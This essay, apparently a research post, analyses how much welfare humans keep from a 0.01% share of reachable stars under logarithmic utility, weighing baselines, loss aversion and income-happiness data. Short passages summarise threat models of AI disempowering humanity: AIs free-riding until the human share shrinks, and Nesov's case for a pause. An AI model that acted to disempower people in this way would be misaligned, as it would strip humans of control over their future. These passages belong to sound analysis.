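In the third row, 99 people out of every 100 lose 4.6 log units and one gains 4.6. In the last row, almost everyone loses as much as they would if humanity gave up 99.99% of the stars and divided the rest equally. The owner's gain is very large but negligible when averaged over ten billion people.

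With logarithmic welfare, the loss from inequality adds to the loss from a small share. If humanity gets 0.01% of the stars and its richest 1% take 99% of that, average welfare is 13.7 log units lower than under an equal division of everything, with 9.2 due to the small share and 4.5 due to inequality. The poorer 99% would still have about 4 × 10³¹ W each, which is 68 log units above subsistence.

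The average can also hide extreme poverty. Suppose humanity has the 0.01% share, but 1% of people, a hundred million, live on 100 W each while the others divide the rest equally. Each of the poor is 72.8 log units below an equal split, but the average falls by only 0.72. That is almost the same drop as when one person takes half of humanity's share and leaves everyone else with five million stars each. A planner who looked only at average log welfare would consider the two outcomes about equally bad.

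## Choose the state from which gains and losses are counted

If ten billion people divide 0.01% of the reachable stars equally, each of them has about 4 × 10³³ W. Whether that is a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. With b for a person's resources at the baseline,

change in welfare = ln(4 × 10³³ / b).

Neutral consumption cancels out, so people who agree about the zero of welfare can still disagree about the baseline.

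| Baseline | Watts per person | Change in log units |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | 10² | +72.8 |
| Present affluence | 10⁴ | +68.2 |
| Half for humans, half for digital minds | 2 × 10³⁷ | −8.5 |
| Full human ownership | 4 × 10³⁷ | −9.2 |

A person has the same ten million stars in every row. The phrase "what humans give up" makes sense only in the last two.

### The case for each baseline

Present affluence is what people in rich countries have, so counting from it shows whether they would end up better or worse off. Counting from the world average would raise the gain to 69.5 log units.

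Almost any share looks like a success from this baseline. Even one quadrillionth of the reachable stars would be a gain of nearly 43 log units, so the change is positive whether the division is fair or token. MacAskill warns that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall far short of what is possible.

Counting watts also leaves out political power. Humans now control nearly all the resources that anyone owns, and under policy C they would control one part in ten thousand. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were a huge majority, democratic principles would entitle them to decide on transfer payments and property rights. Someone who cares about political control may therefore lose something compared with today, however many stars they own.

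Full human ownership fits the view that humans have the first claim on resources nobody owns yet. Shulman and Bostrom consider two defences of such a privilege. Under some contractarian theories, which base moral rules on agreements between the parties, humans may be entitled to a large share if they are much more powerful than digital minds. A community may also be entitled to favour its own members, as states do when they give more aid to their citizens than to poorer foreigners.

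Neither defence is secure. Shulman and Bostrom worry that relying on bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and that people have used similar favouritism to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They still think preserving human property rights could be a wise compromise. But that would mainly protect what people already own, which doesn't include other galaxies.

Subsistence may be a realistic baseline even for people who could own stars. If digital minds can copy themselves cheaply, competition could push wages down to the cost of running one more of them, which may be too little for a human to live on. Without a guaranteed share, someone with no other income might then have only enough to survive, or less. This baseline is also the same for everyone, whatever they own today.

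An equal split fits the view that no group has a special claim. Half for each group is one version, but an equal amount for each individual is closer to how people usually understand equality, and the result then depends on how many digital minds there are:

| Digital minds per human | Humans' part of an equal split | Effect of having 0.01% instead, in log units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −8.5 |
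| 100 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | +4.6 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁰% | +18.4 |

When there are more than 9,999 digital minds per human, policy C gives humans more than an equal split would. The reachable stars could support far more minds than that, about 4 × 10⁴⁷ if each mind ran on 1 W. An equal split would then leave each human with 1 W, a hundredth of what a human body needs. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with an equal basic income, which would have to fall below human subsistence as digital minds multiplied.

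But equality doesn't have to mean equal amounts. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many countries pay disability benefits and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. If a human needs 100 W and a digital mind needs 1 W, a split in proportion to need gives the human 100 times as much. Compared with that split, Policy C is a loss for humans if there are fewer than about a million digital minds per human, and a gain if there are more.

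### What humans could reach without digital minds

For anyone deciding whether to create digital minds, the natural baseline is what humans would have without them. If digital minds make the astronomical wealth possible, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, humans may never have had the option of owning all of it, because the digital minds also have claims on it.

Policy C is a gain of 68 log units if humans would otherwise stay at present affluence, 39 if they would capture the Sun's whole output and go no further, and 14 if they would fill the Milky Way. It is a loss only if humans could use more than 0.01% of the reachable stars (about two million galaxies) on their own.

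They might manage that eventually, since the stars would be there with or without digital minds, and even a delay of a million years would put very few galaxies out of reach. If digital minds only speed up expansion, later generations of humans could have had nearly everything without them, and policy C leaves those generations about 9.2 log units worse off. People alive today would be long dead by then, so for them a slow expansion may be little better than none. Policy C could therefore be an enormous gain for them but a loss for their distant descendants.

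The choice of baseline affects an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Agar argues that humans have a reason to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, power and potential for well-being, since such beings might have a dominant claim to scarce resources. One defense of this conclusion is that we have duties only to people who already exist, so creating new minds would be wrong if it harmed existing people. But whether it harms them depends on what they would have had otherwise. If they would have kept their 10 kW, an arrangement that reliably gives them ten million stars each does them no material harm. The objection to creating new minds is much stronger if the arrangement is likely to break down.

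The counterfactual also depends on whether machines could do all the work without being conscious or having interests of their own. If they could, humans could own all the wealth without anyone else having a claim to it. If the work requires minds with moral status, humans could keep everything only by giving the workers nothing. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it, and that successfully aligned AIs may be due compensation for the great benefit they provide. They add that consent is not always enough, since an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an exploited underclass. On these principles, part of the 9.2 log units was never rightfully available to humans, so giving it up should not count as a sacrifice.

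### Whether 9.2 log units is a lot

The loss of 9.2 log units is a little more than an eighth of the gain from present affluence to the 0.01% share. It is about 1.6 times the 5.8 log units gained in rising from $120 to $40,000 a year, and twice the rise from subsistence to present affluence when that rise is measured in energy.

In the second comparison, the rise from $120 to $40,000 is the difference between barely staying alive and having plenty of food, medicine, education and free time. If welfare is logarithmic, going from ten million stars to a hundred billion is worth more than that. A planner who could give a billion people either one of these increases should therefore choose the stars. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that welfare is still logarithmic at such sizes, but can't keep the logarithm and also call the loss trivial.

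The first comparison depends on the gain being enormous. If the endowment were only the Sun's output, a 0.01% share would be a gain of about 20 log units over present affluence, and the loss of 9.2 would be nearly half as large as the gain. If the endowment were 10,000 times present affluence, the share would equal present affluence and bring no gain.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay about how abundance could reduce conflict, uses the first kind of comparison. It considers two parties dividing resources that grow by a factor of 1,000, and suggests that the difference between getting 50% and 90% of the total looks relatively small from where they start. If each party starts with half, receiving 50% of the enlarged total is a gain of 6.91 log units, and receiving 90% is a gain of 7.50. The difference of 0.59 is small next to 6.91, but moving from 50% to 90% without any growth is also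 worth 0.59. On a logarithmic scale, growth adds a large gain for both sides without reducing the value of getting a larger share.

The essay bases the weaker incentive on a claim separate from the logarithm, that the perceived value of a difference depends on the situation from which people view it. In a footnote, it supports this claim by comparing a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. The logarithm values the two doublings equally, but most people who live on $100,000 would care far more about the first. The essay concludes that its argument works only if people face the whole expansion as a single decision.

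That is psychologically plausible, but it suggests a bargain may not last. People who live on 10 kW may happily settle for 0.01% of the stars. Once they have it, they no longer count gains from 10 kW, and the other 99.99% may start to matter to them. Shulman and Bostrom say the greater challenge is to prevent either side from trampling the other after the bargain is made.

A smaller share makes the two comparisons harder to reconcile. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with common-sense values take the Milky Way while total utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. They think both groups could get very nearly the best future by their own standards. This is plausible if common-sense values need only one galaxy. But if ten billion people with logarithmic welfare share the Milky Way, each is 54 log units better off than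 at present affluence and 23 worse off than if the group owned every accessible galaxy.

### If losses weigh twice as much

Many people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing, a tendency called loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh 1.955 times as much as gains on average (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). If that ratio applies here and we count from full ownership, falling to the 0.01% share is a loss weighted at 9.21 × 1.955 = 18.0 log units (range 16.8 to 19.4). If we count from present affluence instead, both outcomes are gains, and the difference between them stays at 9.21.

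The factor of two doesn't hold for many people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in three representative US samples, using real incentives. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles with a possible loss that would lose them money on average. For such people, the move to policy C might count as a loss of less than 9.2 log units. Nobody has tested whether a ratio from ordinary gambles holds for the loss of 99.99% of a galactic fortune.

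Even if the number is right, it may not belong in a moral judgment. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, treat this as a separate choice by whoever is judging. They write welfare as

ordinary benefit + π × (extra benefit or cost from comparison with the baseline),

where π is 1 if the comparison reflects what people genuinely care about and 0 if it is a bias. For policy C, counted from full ownership, the extra cost is 8.8 log units. The total loss is therefore 18.0 if π is 1 and 9.2 if π is 0.

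In the simplest model of loss aversion, Reck and Seibold find that lowering the baseline improves welfare whether the feeling of loss matters or is a bias. In the first case it makes the loss smaller, and in the second it stops people from giving up too much to avoid the loss. Their example is Germany's normal retirement age, at which many workers retire without a financial reason. Raising that age lowers the amount of retirement that people expect, so the simple model implies that governments should set it as high as possible. Reck and Seibold give several reasons not to go that far, including that people might not find an extreme retirement age credible.

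By the same logic, persuading people that they never had a claim to the stars would spare each of them a loss of 8.8 log units without giving them anything. This is a disturbing result that would benefit whoever wanted the stars, and it is a good reason not to let people's expectations determine what they are owed.

Double counting can also lead people to reject a deal that would leave everyone richer. Suppose digital minds offer humans a technology that makes each watt a million times as useful, in return for 99.99% of humanity's energy. People could then do 100 times as much as before, a gain of 4.6 log units. But if they list the technology as a gain of 13.8 and the energy as a loss of 18.0, they will turn the deal down.

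Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a well-known experiment in which wording alone changed people's judgments. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When another group was told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, only 22% did. Bostrom and Ord argue that people making ethical judgments should try to get them right, not just report what they like. Under the test in their title, people who oppose a change must say whether the opposite change would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is best. Someone who would defend a human share of 100% if humans already had it, and 0.01% if they had that instead, needs to give the same kind of explanation.

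The best argument on the other side is that losing things hurts. A family that loses its home suffers in a way that a family that never owned one does not. Chapman and colleagues also found that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability, which suggests that it isn't a simple mistake. Bostrom and Ord accept that people's emotional reactions are consequences of a choice and must be taken into account. They discuss an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and about 90% declined to swap, and they acknowledge that the students may have become attached to what they were given.

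Both sides can be right if one counts the distress a loss causes instead of doubling every loss. The distress then matters where people feel it and for as long as it lasts, and Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long such feelings will last. Nobody today is attached to a galaxy, so a division agreed now would cause little distress, while a fall below present affluence would cause a great deal. One reason to agree on the division early is that the owners might suffer badly if humans first took all the stars and had to hand over 99.99% of them generations later.

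## Work out what a small share is worth and where the answer reverses

A 0.01% share is four tenfold steps below the whole endowment, so it retains a fraction 1 − 4/N of the whole's welfare, where N is the number of tenfold steps from the resource level at which welfare is zero to the whole endowment. N depends on how rich people could become and on where the zero is.

The table gives the result for five endowments, each expressed as a multiple of present affluence per person. The third column sets the zero point at present affluence. The last column sets it at neutral consumption, which is $99 a year based on Jones's estimate of 6 log units for a present-day year. This is 2.6 tenfold steps below present affluence.

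| Whole endowment (present affluence = 1) | Share of 0.01% | Retained fraction, zero at present affluence | Retained fraction, zero at neutral consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.1 | −33% | 29% |
| 10⁴ | 1 | 0% | 39% |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 33% | 54% |
| 10¹³ (about an equal split of the Sun's output) | 10⁹ | 69% | 74% |
| 10³⁴ (about all the reachable stars) | 10³⁰ | 88% | 89% |

In the top row, the whole endowment is $40 million a year for each person and the share is $4,000. With the zero at present affluence, or $40,000:

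welfare of the whole = ln(40,000,000 / 40,000) = ln 1,000 = 6.91

welfare of the share = ln(4,000 / 40,000) = ln 0.1 = −2.30

retained fraction = −2.30 / 6.91 = −33%.

Moving the zero down to neutral consumption adds 6 log units to both levels:

welfare of the whole = 6.91 + 6 = 12.91

welfare of the share = −2.30 + 6 = 3.70

retained fraction = 3.70 / 12.91 = 29%.

A negative percentage can be interpreted as a gamble. At −33%, a person with logarithmic welfare would be indifferent between keeping $40,000 a year and taking a three-in-four chance of $4,000 with a one-in-four chance of $40 million.

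### What "90+%" requires

For a 0.01% share to keep 90% of the value, four steps can be at most a tenth of the total, so N must be at least 40. The whole endowment must then be at least 10⁴⁰ times the resources at which welfare is zero. In general, if someone claims that a share f keeps a fraction r of the value,

N = log₁₀(1/f) / (1 − r).

For "95% as good", N would have to be 80, and for "99% as good" it would have to be 400.

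The resources of the reachable stars are not quite enough to reach 40. The endowment would have to be a million times larger if we count from present affluence, or about 2,500 times larger if we count from neutral consumption. Feeding matter to black holes would make it only about 100 times larger. Waiting 500 billion years for a colder universe would be enough to reach 40, but only for people whose welfare comes from computation. Even at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, the retained fraction would be about 94%.

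Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" is close to what the logarithm gives, if a little high for people who need food and sunlight. A slightly larger share would reach 90%, about 0.02% counted from neutral consumption or 0.04% counted from present affluence. The figure also changes fairly little if assumptions about space travel are wrong. At a tenth of the speed of light, people could reach a thousandth as many stars, but the two results would fall only to 87% and 88%.

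Valuing humanity's survival separately could also raise policy C's retained fraction to 90%. Suppose someone sets the zero at extinction and considers extinction 8 log units worse than their own death. That adds 8 units to the value of both the share and the whole, which raises the retained fraction from 89% to just over 90%.

### An economy a thousand times richer

A thousandfold increase in resources takes ten doublings and doesn't require space travel. Even then, a 0.01% share of the resulting total would leave people with a tenth of what they have now. This is a loss relative to present affluence, but relative to neutral consumption it still provides 29% of the welfare that the full amount would. In the gamble reading, $4,000 a year for certain is as good as a 29% chance of $40 million a year and a 71% chance of death.

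People are exactly as well off as now when their share is one divided by the growth in resources. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this rule in *Open Thread 415*, which addresses well-off people who fear joining a permanent underclass. If the economy grows a hundredfold, he argues, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep them as well off as today, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. He expects the world to reach that target, since Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He also warns that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

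This target is by definition worth 0% of the maximum when measured from present affluence. If we measure from neutral consumption instead, it is worth 57% after hundredfold growth and 30% after millionfold growth. People would live equally well in both cases, but the percentage falls because the maximum rises. Alexander's claim is about avoiding a loss, so none of these percentages counts against it.

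The human share may also shrink after people have agreed on it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs that each give humans some of their resources and grow in proportion to what they keep. Any AI that cares about humans benefits when another AI gives to them, so each prefers to leave the giving to the others. If even one AI gives too little weight to human welfare, the human share falls within a finite time until it provides no more than humans consumed before AI.

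If that level is present affluence, people who started with 0.01% of the reachable stars would end up with 0% of the maximum on one scale and 7% on the other. The 88% and 89% in the table apply only if the share lasts.

### When the zero stops mattering

The two columns differ by 62 percentage points in the top row, by 5 for the Sun and by 1 for all the reachable stars. Lowering the zero by 2.6 steps changes the retained fraction by

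4/N − 4/(N + 2.6) = 10.4 / [N(N + 2.6)],

so the effect shrinks roughly with the square of N.

Uncertainty about neutral consumption therefore matters much less for cosmic endowments. The estimates of 38 cents and $12,600 a year give retained fractions of 50% and −14% in the thousandfold economy, but 89.7% and 88.4% for all the reachable stars. If the endowment is that large and welfare is logarithmic, judging whether policy C is nearly as good as policy A doesn't require settling the debate about very poor lives.

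But this holds only for zeros on a human scale. If the zero is the Milky Way that humans could arguably have filled without digital minds, the whole endowment is only 10.3 steps above it, and policy C keeps 61%. If the zero is an equal split of the Sun's output, policy C keeps 81%.

### Eleven percent of the maximum, or a year and a half of life

In the bottom row, where the zero is set at neutral consumption, policy C falls 11% short of the maximum. That percentage looks small, but it amounts to 9.2 log units for every year a person lives. A year of affluent life today is worth 6 log units more than being dead, so the loss is about 1.5 times that difference.

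On this scale, a year with the 0.01% share is worth as much as 12.5 present-day years, and a year with the whole endowment is worth as much as 14. Whether the loss seems minor depends on whether one focuses on how close 12.5 is to 14 or on how much a year and a half of life means to a person.

A planner who adds up log units would have to let one person die three years early so that two others, with ten million stars each, could have a hundred billion each for one year. The extra stars add 18.4 log units in total, and the three lost years of present-day life are worth 18.

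Few people would accept that, which suggests they don't believe the extra stars are worth 9.2 log units. They may think welfare levels off as resources grow. In that case policy C does even better than 89%, but not because welfare is logarithmic.

The same scale also limits how much cosmic wealth is worth. Forty years at present affluence total 240 log units, while three years with ten million stars total 225, so a person with 40 years left should turn down the stars if accepting them would mean dying after three years.

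### The Milky Way alone

Humans might get one galaxy instead of 0.01% of everything. The Milky Way is one of about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which puts it 10.3 tenfold steps below the total. With the zero at present affluence, ten billion people who shared the Milky Way would keep

1 − 10.3/34 = 70%

of the value of owning everything. With the zero at neutral consumption they would keep 72%.

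In *Better Futures* terms, this passes the 0.5 mark for mostly-great but not the 0.9 mark for near-best. (Putting the zero at extinction, as the series does, would raise the figure by however much humanity's survival is worth in itself. To reach 0.9, survival would have to be worth about 150 log units per person per year, or 25 years of present-day life.)

If value is linear in resources, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the Milky Way as worth 0.000000005% of the maximum. Policy C's 0.01% of the galaxies is then two million times as good as the Milky Way, but only about a quarter better on the logarithmic scale.

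The thresholds also become much easier to meet. On the logarithmic scale, humans would need four to eight million galaxies for a near-best future, but several hundred to ten thousand stars, shared among ten billion people, would be enough for a mostly-great one. On a linear view, a mostly-great future takes at least ten billion galaxies, with nearly all of them put to the best possible use.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't calculate a logarithmic case. They set aside all views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because they think such views combine the faults of the alternatives. One fault is that the value of what happens in one region depends on what exists elsewhere. The other is fanaticism, a willingness to give up a very good outcome for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

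The second charge, fanaticism, is weak against a logarithmic view at these sizes. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate it by comparing a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A linear view values the gamble far more highly. On a logarithmic view, if ten billion people share the Sun's output and death is the zero, they have 43% of the value of owning every reachable star, so the gamble would need at least a 43% chance of success to match the guaranteed utopia.

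The first objection matters less for a person's own welfare than for the value of the universe. Few people find it strange that a second house is worth less to someone than the first, but it is stranger to claim that a happy civilization in one galaxy matters less because other galaxies have them too.

### A millionth of the reachable universe

People rarely say what scale they have in mind when they judge a small share. The prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which is about the reason for a good result, defines an outcome as okay if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing people don't die or suffer another awful fate. In an online discussion of this threshold, one commenter asked why 20% is okay but 0.00002% is not, since a pension of 0.00002% of the cosmic endowment would probably feel great. Another replied that both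 amounts seem infinite to us now, but that people living on the smaller one will notice they could have had a million times more.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a fraction of the value as a fraction of the resources. If welfare is logarithmic and zero is set at neutral consumption, people would reach 20% of the maximum value at about 50,000 times present affluence, which takes far less than one star each. If zero is set at present affluence instead, they would need about six million times as much as now, which is still a tiny part of the endowment.

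If value is measured from neutral consumption, 0.00002% of the resources provides 82% of the value of having all of them, and 20% provides 98%. This supports the commenter who would be happy with the pension. But the reply also has some merit, because the gap between the two shares is 13.8 log units, equivalent to 2.3 present-day years of life for every year lived.

A third commenter compared differences instead. To this person, the gap between extinction and a millionth of the reachable universe feels bigger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth. It feels much bigger than it would if every galaxy counted equally, but not infinitely bigger, as it would be under a plain logarithm.

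The numbers fit this judgment well. If death has a welfare of 0, going from extinction to a millionth of the resources is worth 70.5 log units, which is 5.8 times the 12.2 gained by going from a millionth to a fifth. On a linear scale, the second gain is about 200,000 times the first.

The judgment would reverse if the whole endowment were less than about 500 million times present affluence. The two gaps are equal at that size, and below it, going from a millionth to a fifth is worth more than going from extinction to a millionth. If humans could only ever use the Sun's output, the gap between extinction and a millionth would still be larger, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 5.8.

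Another commenter compared the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where surviving without winning is an okay outcome. If the prize is $40 million a year, a survivor who lives on $40,000 has 46% of the winner's welfare, and a larger prize would lower that percentage. The survivor has good reason to feel relieved in either case. "Okay" here means having avoided the disaster, which a percentage of the winner's welfare doesn't measure.

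Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry that only oligarchs will have a good time after AI transforms the economy. He later described the consolation prize as a moon in somebody else's galaxy, and admitted he had probably got the tone wrong. A moon the size of ours, at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, would catch about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ W of light. Its owner would be 28 log units above present affluence and would have 36% of the value of an equal split of everything, or 40% counted from neutral consumption. Each year with a moon would therefore bring a gain worth more than four and a half present-day years of life, but would still fall short of "mostly-great".

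### Nesov's case against a sliver

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that getting only a tiny part of the cosmos would be a grave loss for humanity, even if everyone who lived there were happy. He thinks this outcome is likely if AI development continues on its present path. An advanced AI that cared even slightly about humanity could keep it alive with very few of its resources, and would have no reason to make people's lives worse than their share allows.

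A small share would still limit how powerful people's minds could become. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people with a small share could never match the AIs in charge. It would also limit how long people and civilizations can last, because stars will eventually burn out and the remaining resources will run down.

The retained fractions in the table seem to contradict Nesov, but they assume that everyone lives equally long in every outcome. His argument drops that assumption. Suppose a person owns a fixed stock of resources, S, and can live for as long as it lasts. Someone who uses x a year lives S/x years, so

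lifetime welfare = (S/x) × ln(x/x₀).

This is highest when x is e times neutral consumption, which gives

lifetime welfare = S / (e × x₀).

Lifetime welfare is now proportional to resources. Welfare within each year is still logarithmic in consumption, but a 0.01% share is worth only 0.01% as much as the whole. If neutral consumption is $99 a year, the best plan is to live on about $269 a year for as long as possible. Lifetime welfare is proportional to resources at any fixed standard of living, not just this frugal one, because ten thousand times the resources pay for ten thousand times as many years.

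If there is a longest possible or longest desirable lifespan, and the share is already more than enough to support it, extra resources can only improve each year, so the logarithm applies again. Suppose the whole endowment would last a person ten trillion years and the share would last a billion. Whether policy C is nearly as good as policy A then depends on how much a person who has lived for a billion years would still gain from living longer. They may gain very little or as much as ever, and we can't tell which from the evidence about incomes and risky jobs.

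Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean everything that grows out of our civilization, including minds that were never human. If the population can grow with the resources, total welfare is again roughly proportional to the share.

He uses the argument to support a long pause in AI development. If AIs would give humanity a small share of the cosmos within ten years, humanity might get far more by waiting, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years. By Ord's estimates, the reachable part of the cosmos would hardly shrink in that time.

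The retained fraction is how likely success must be to justify waiting. Suppose humans can either have policy C for certain or wait for a chance to own everything, and they go extinct if they fail. If death counts as zero and lifespans are equal, someone with logarithmic welfare should wait only if the chance of success is above 89%. If lifetime welfare is proportional to resources, any chance above 0.01% is enough. Nesov is optimistic about the odds because he thinks humans cause nearly all the extinction risk on that timescale, and a civilization that could enforce a lasting pause could probably control the rest.

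Even if the wait is perfectly safe, people who live during those 1,000 years at present affluence each miss about 69 log units a year compared with having the 0.01% share. Everyone afterwards gains 9.2 a year. If the population stays the same and everybody's years count equally, the gains make up for the losses after about another 7,500 years. This overstates the losses, since the 0.01% share is about two million galaxies, and nobody could cross more than a small part of the Milky Way in a thousand years.

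A few thousand years is a short time for the benefits of waiting to make up for the losses if a civilization might last billions of years, so a logarithmic view can support Nesov's conclusion without his point about lifespans. But the people who bear those losses would all be dead by then. Nesov accepts that the main remaining argument for speed is the health and longer lives of people alive now, though he scorns putting that ahead of the whole future.

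### Checking an "x% as good" claim

Suppose someone says that having 1% of an economy a million times richer than today's would be 80% as good for people as having all of it.

1. **Separate the two percentages.** The 1% is a share of resources and the 80% is a fraction of welfare. If the claim is about the total value of a population that grows with its resources, the right figure may be 1%.
2. **Find the implied zero.** The share is two tenfold steps below the whole, so N = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. The whole is $40 billion a year per person, which puts the zero at $4 a year.
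3. **Try a zero you can defend.** Neutral consumption of $99 gives 77%, and present affluence gives 67%.
4. **Compare the share with what people have today.** At $400 million a year, it is 10,000 times present affluence, so nobody becomes poorer.
5. **State the loss without a percentage.** It is 4.6 log units a year, or about three quarters of the value of a present-day year of life.
6. **Ask what the other 99% would buy.** If it would buy longer lives instead of richer years, 80% is far too high.

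## Test whether the logarithm holds at such sizes

Studies of wellbeing and income cover people living on anything from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, a range of three or four factors of ten. Policy C's share is 30 factors of ten above present affluence. The 89% figure for its retained fraction therefore depends on the logarithmic rule holding across that range, and we can check the rule over only about a tenth of it.

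### What the surveys find

For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Killingsworth used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across 1.7 million answers, reported well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, with a slope of 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 for higher ones. Life satisfaction also rose linearly with the logarithm of income.

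Earlier studies had found that daily feelings stop improving once income reaches about $75,000. Killingsworth suggests that this was because they used yes-or-no questions. More than 70% of their poorest respondents already gave the most positive answer available, and so did more than 80% of the richer ones. That left little room for the answers to improve, even if people's feelings kept improving with income.

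The straight line describes averages, and individuals vary so much around it that differences in log income explained less than 1% of the variation in how people felt. Killingsworth, Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman, who co-wrote the best-known plateau study, later concluded that happiness does level off above $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth of people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, finds the evidence for that threshold weak, because the three researchers took the $100,000 from the older study instead of estimating it from the newer data.

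The logarithm also fits worldwide data fairly well. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) analyzed answers from 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Each additional log unit of household income was associated with 0.57 more points, or 0.45 among people in the same country. The logarithm fitted well up to about $11,500 a year, which covers three quarters of the respondents, but slightly underestimated the wellbeing of most richer people.

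Another global analysis, *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, found instead that a one-unit increase in log income had its largest effect at about $665 a year. The effect stayed positive but shrank at higher incomes, which would mean that welfare there grows more slowly than a logarithm.

Data on the very rich are scarce. Killingsworth told Nautilus in 2023 that his data were good up to about $500,000 a year (*Does More Money Make Us Happier?*). He has since compared ordinary earners with a group of millionaires and another drawn from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, and the wealthiest groups scored close to 6.

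The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people who earned $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and the poor. If a low income is $15,000 and a middle income is $75,000, the difference is fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, a gap three times as large would require three more fivefold increases, to $9.4 million a year. CBS News gives the assets of the extremely rich in the study as $3 million to $7.9 million, which could not produce such an income. Either welfare rises faster than a logarithm at high incomes, or rich people are more satisfied for other reasons as well. Killingsworth doubts that money alone would make such a big difference for most people.

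### A raise for everyone

Policy C differs from a pay rise because nobody has to work for it. Killingsworth more recently studied nearly 30,000 American workers and found that their happiness rose with their own pay only outside working hours (Knowledge at Wharton, *More Money Makes People Happier but Not at Work*). Workers were happier both at work and at leisure when someone else in their household earned more. Surveys of earned income may therefore understate how much unearned wealth would raise happiness.

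But policy C would also make everyone richer at once, so the growth of whole countries is a closer comparison than one person's raise, though the evidence is weaker. *Easterlin Paradox* (2026), an analysis of 156 countries from 2010 to 2024, found that each extra log unit of national income per head went with 0.78 more points on the ladder across countries, and 1.34 more within a country over time. The larger figure may come from booms and recessions, which move income and mood together. Of the separate lines fitted to 148 countries, 41% sloped downward.

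Oparina and colleagues found no significant effect of growth in rich countries. Their estimate was 1.2 points per log unit, but it fell to 0.27 when they adjusted for unemployment, health, social support, corruption and similar conditions. The margin of error on the lower figure runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, a range that includes both no benefit and a larger benefit than individuals get from a raise. If people in rich countries mostly care about having more than their neighbours, an equal division of the stars would do less for them than the logarithm implies.

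### A life of 48 out of 10

When Oparina and colleagues left out the highest and lowest 1% of incomes in each country, the best straight line was

ladder score = 0.648 + 0.592 × ln(income).

It reaches 10 at an income of about $7 million a year, where ln(income) is 15.8. Their line for countries reaches 10 at about $5 million per person, and the line in *Easterlin Paradox* at about $2.5 million. These incomes are only 60 to 180 times present affluence. If the first line continued past 10, a person with policy C's share would score 48 out of 10, and a person with an equal part of the whole endowment would score 53.

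Nobody can report a 48, because the ladder ends at 10. The top is the best possible life for the respondent, so people who became immensely rich might raise their idea of that life and still report an 8. Their welfare could then keep rising after their answers had stopped rising. Alternatively, there may really be a best possible life, and they would already be close to it. We can't tell which is true from answers on this scale.

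The ways money makes people happier might run out at such sizes. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and how they felt. Extra income was especially good at reducing bad feelings below $80,000, and did more to increase good ones above it. Someone who owns ten million stars already has few financial worries, and it is hard to see how a hundred billion stars would give them much more control over their life.

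### A family of curves

Economists often describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number γ (gamma). If c is consumption as a multiple of present affluence, a small extra amount adds welfare in proportion to

c^−γ.

A person who consumes ten times as much as another values an extra dollar a tenth as much if γ = 1, the logarithmic case, and a hundredth as much if γ = 2. If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit.

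Jones sets the level of each curve so that a year at present affluence is worth 6, which matches what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. The welfare of a year is then

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or 6 + ln c when γ = 1. With γ = 2 it becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

The first doubling of present affluence adds 0.5, the next 0.25, the next 0.125, and so on. Any number of doublings adds less than 1 in total, so nobody's welfare can reach 7. With a logarithm, every doubling adds 0.69.

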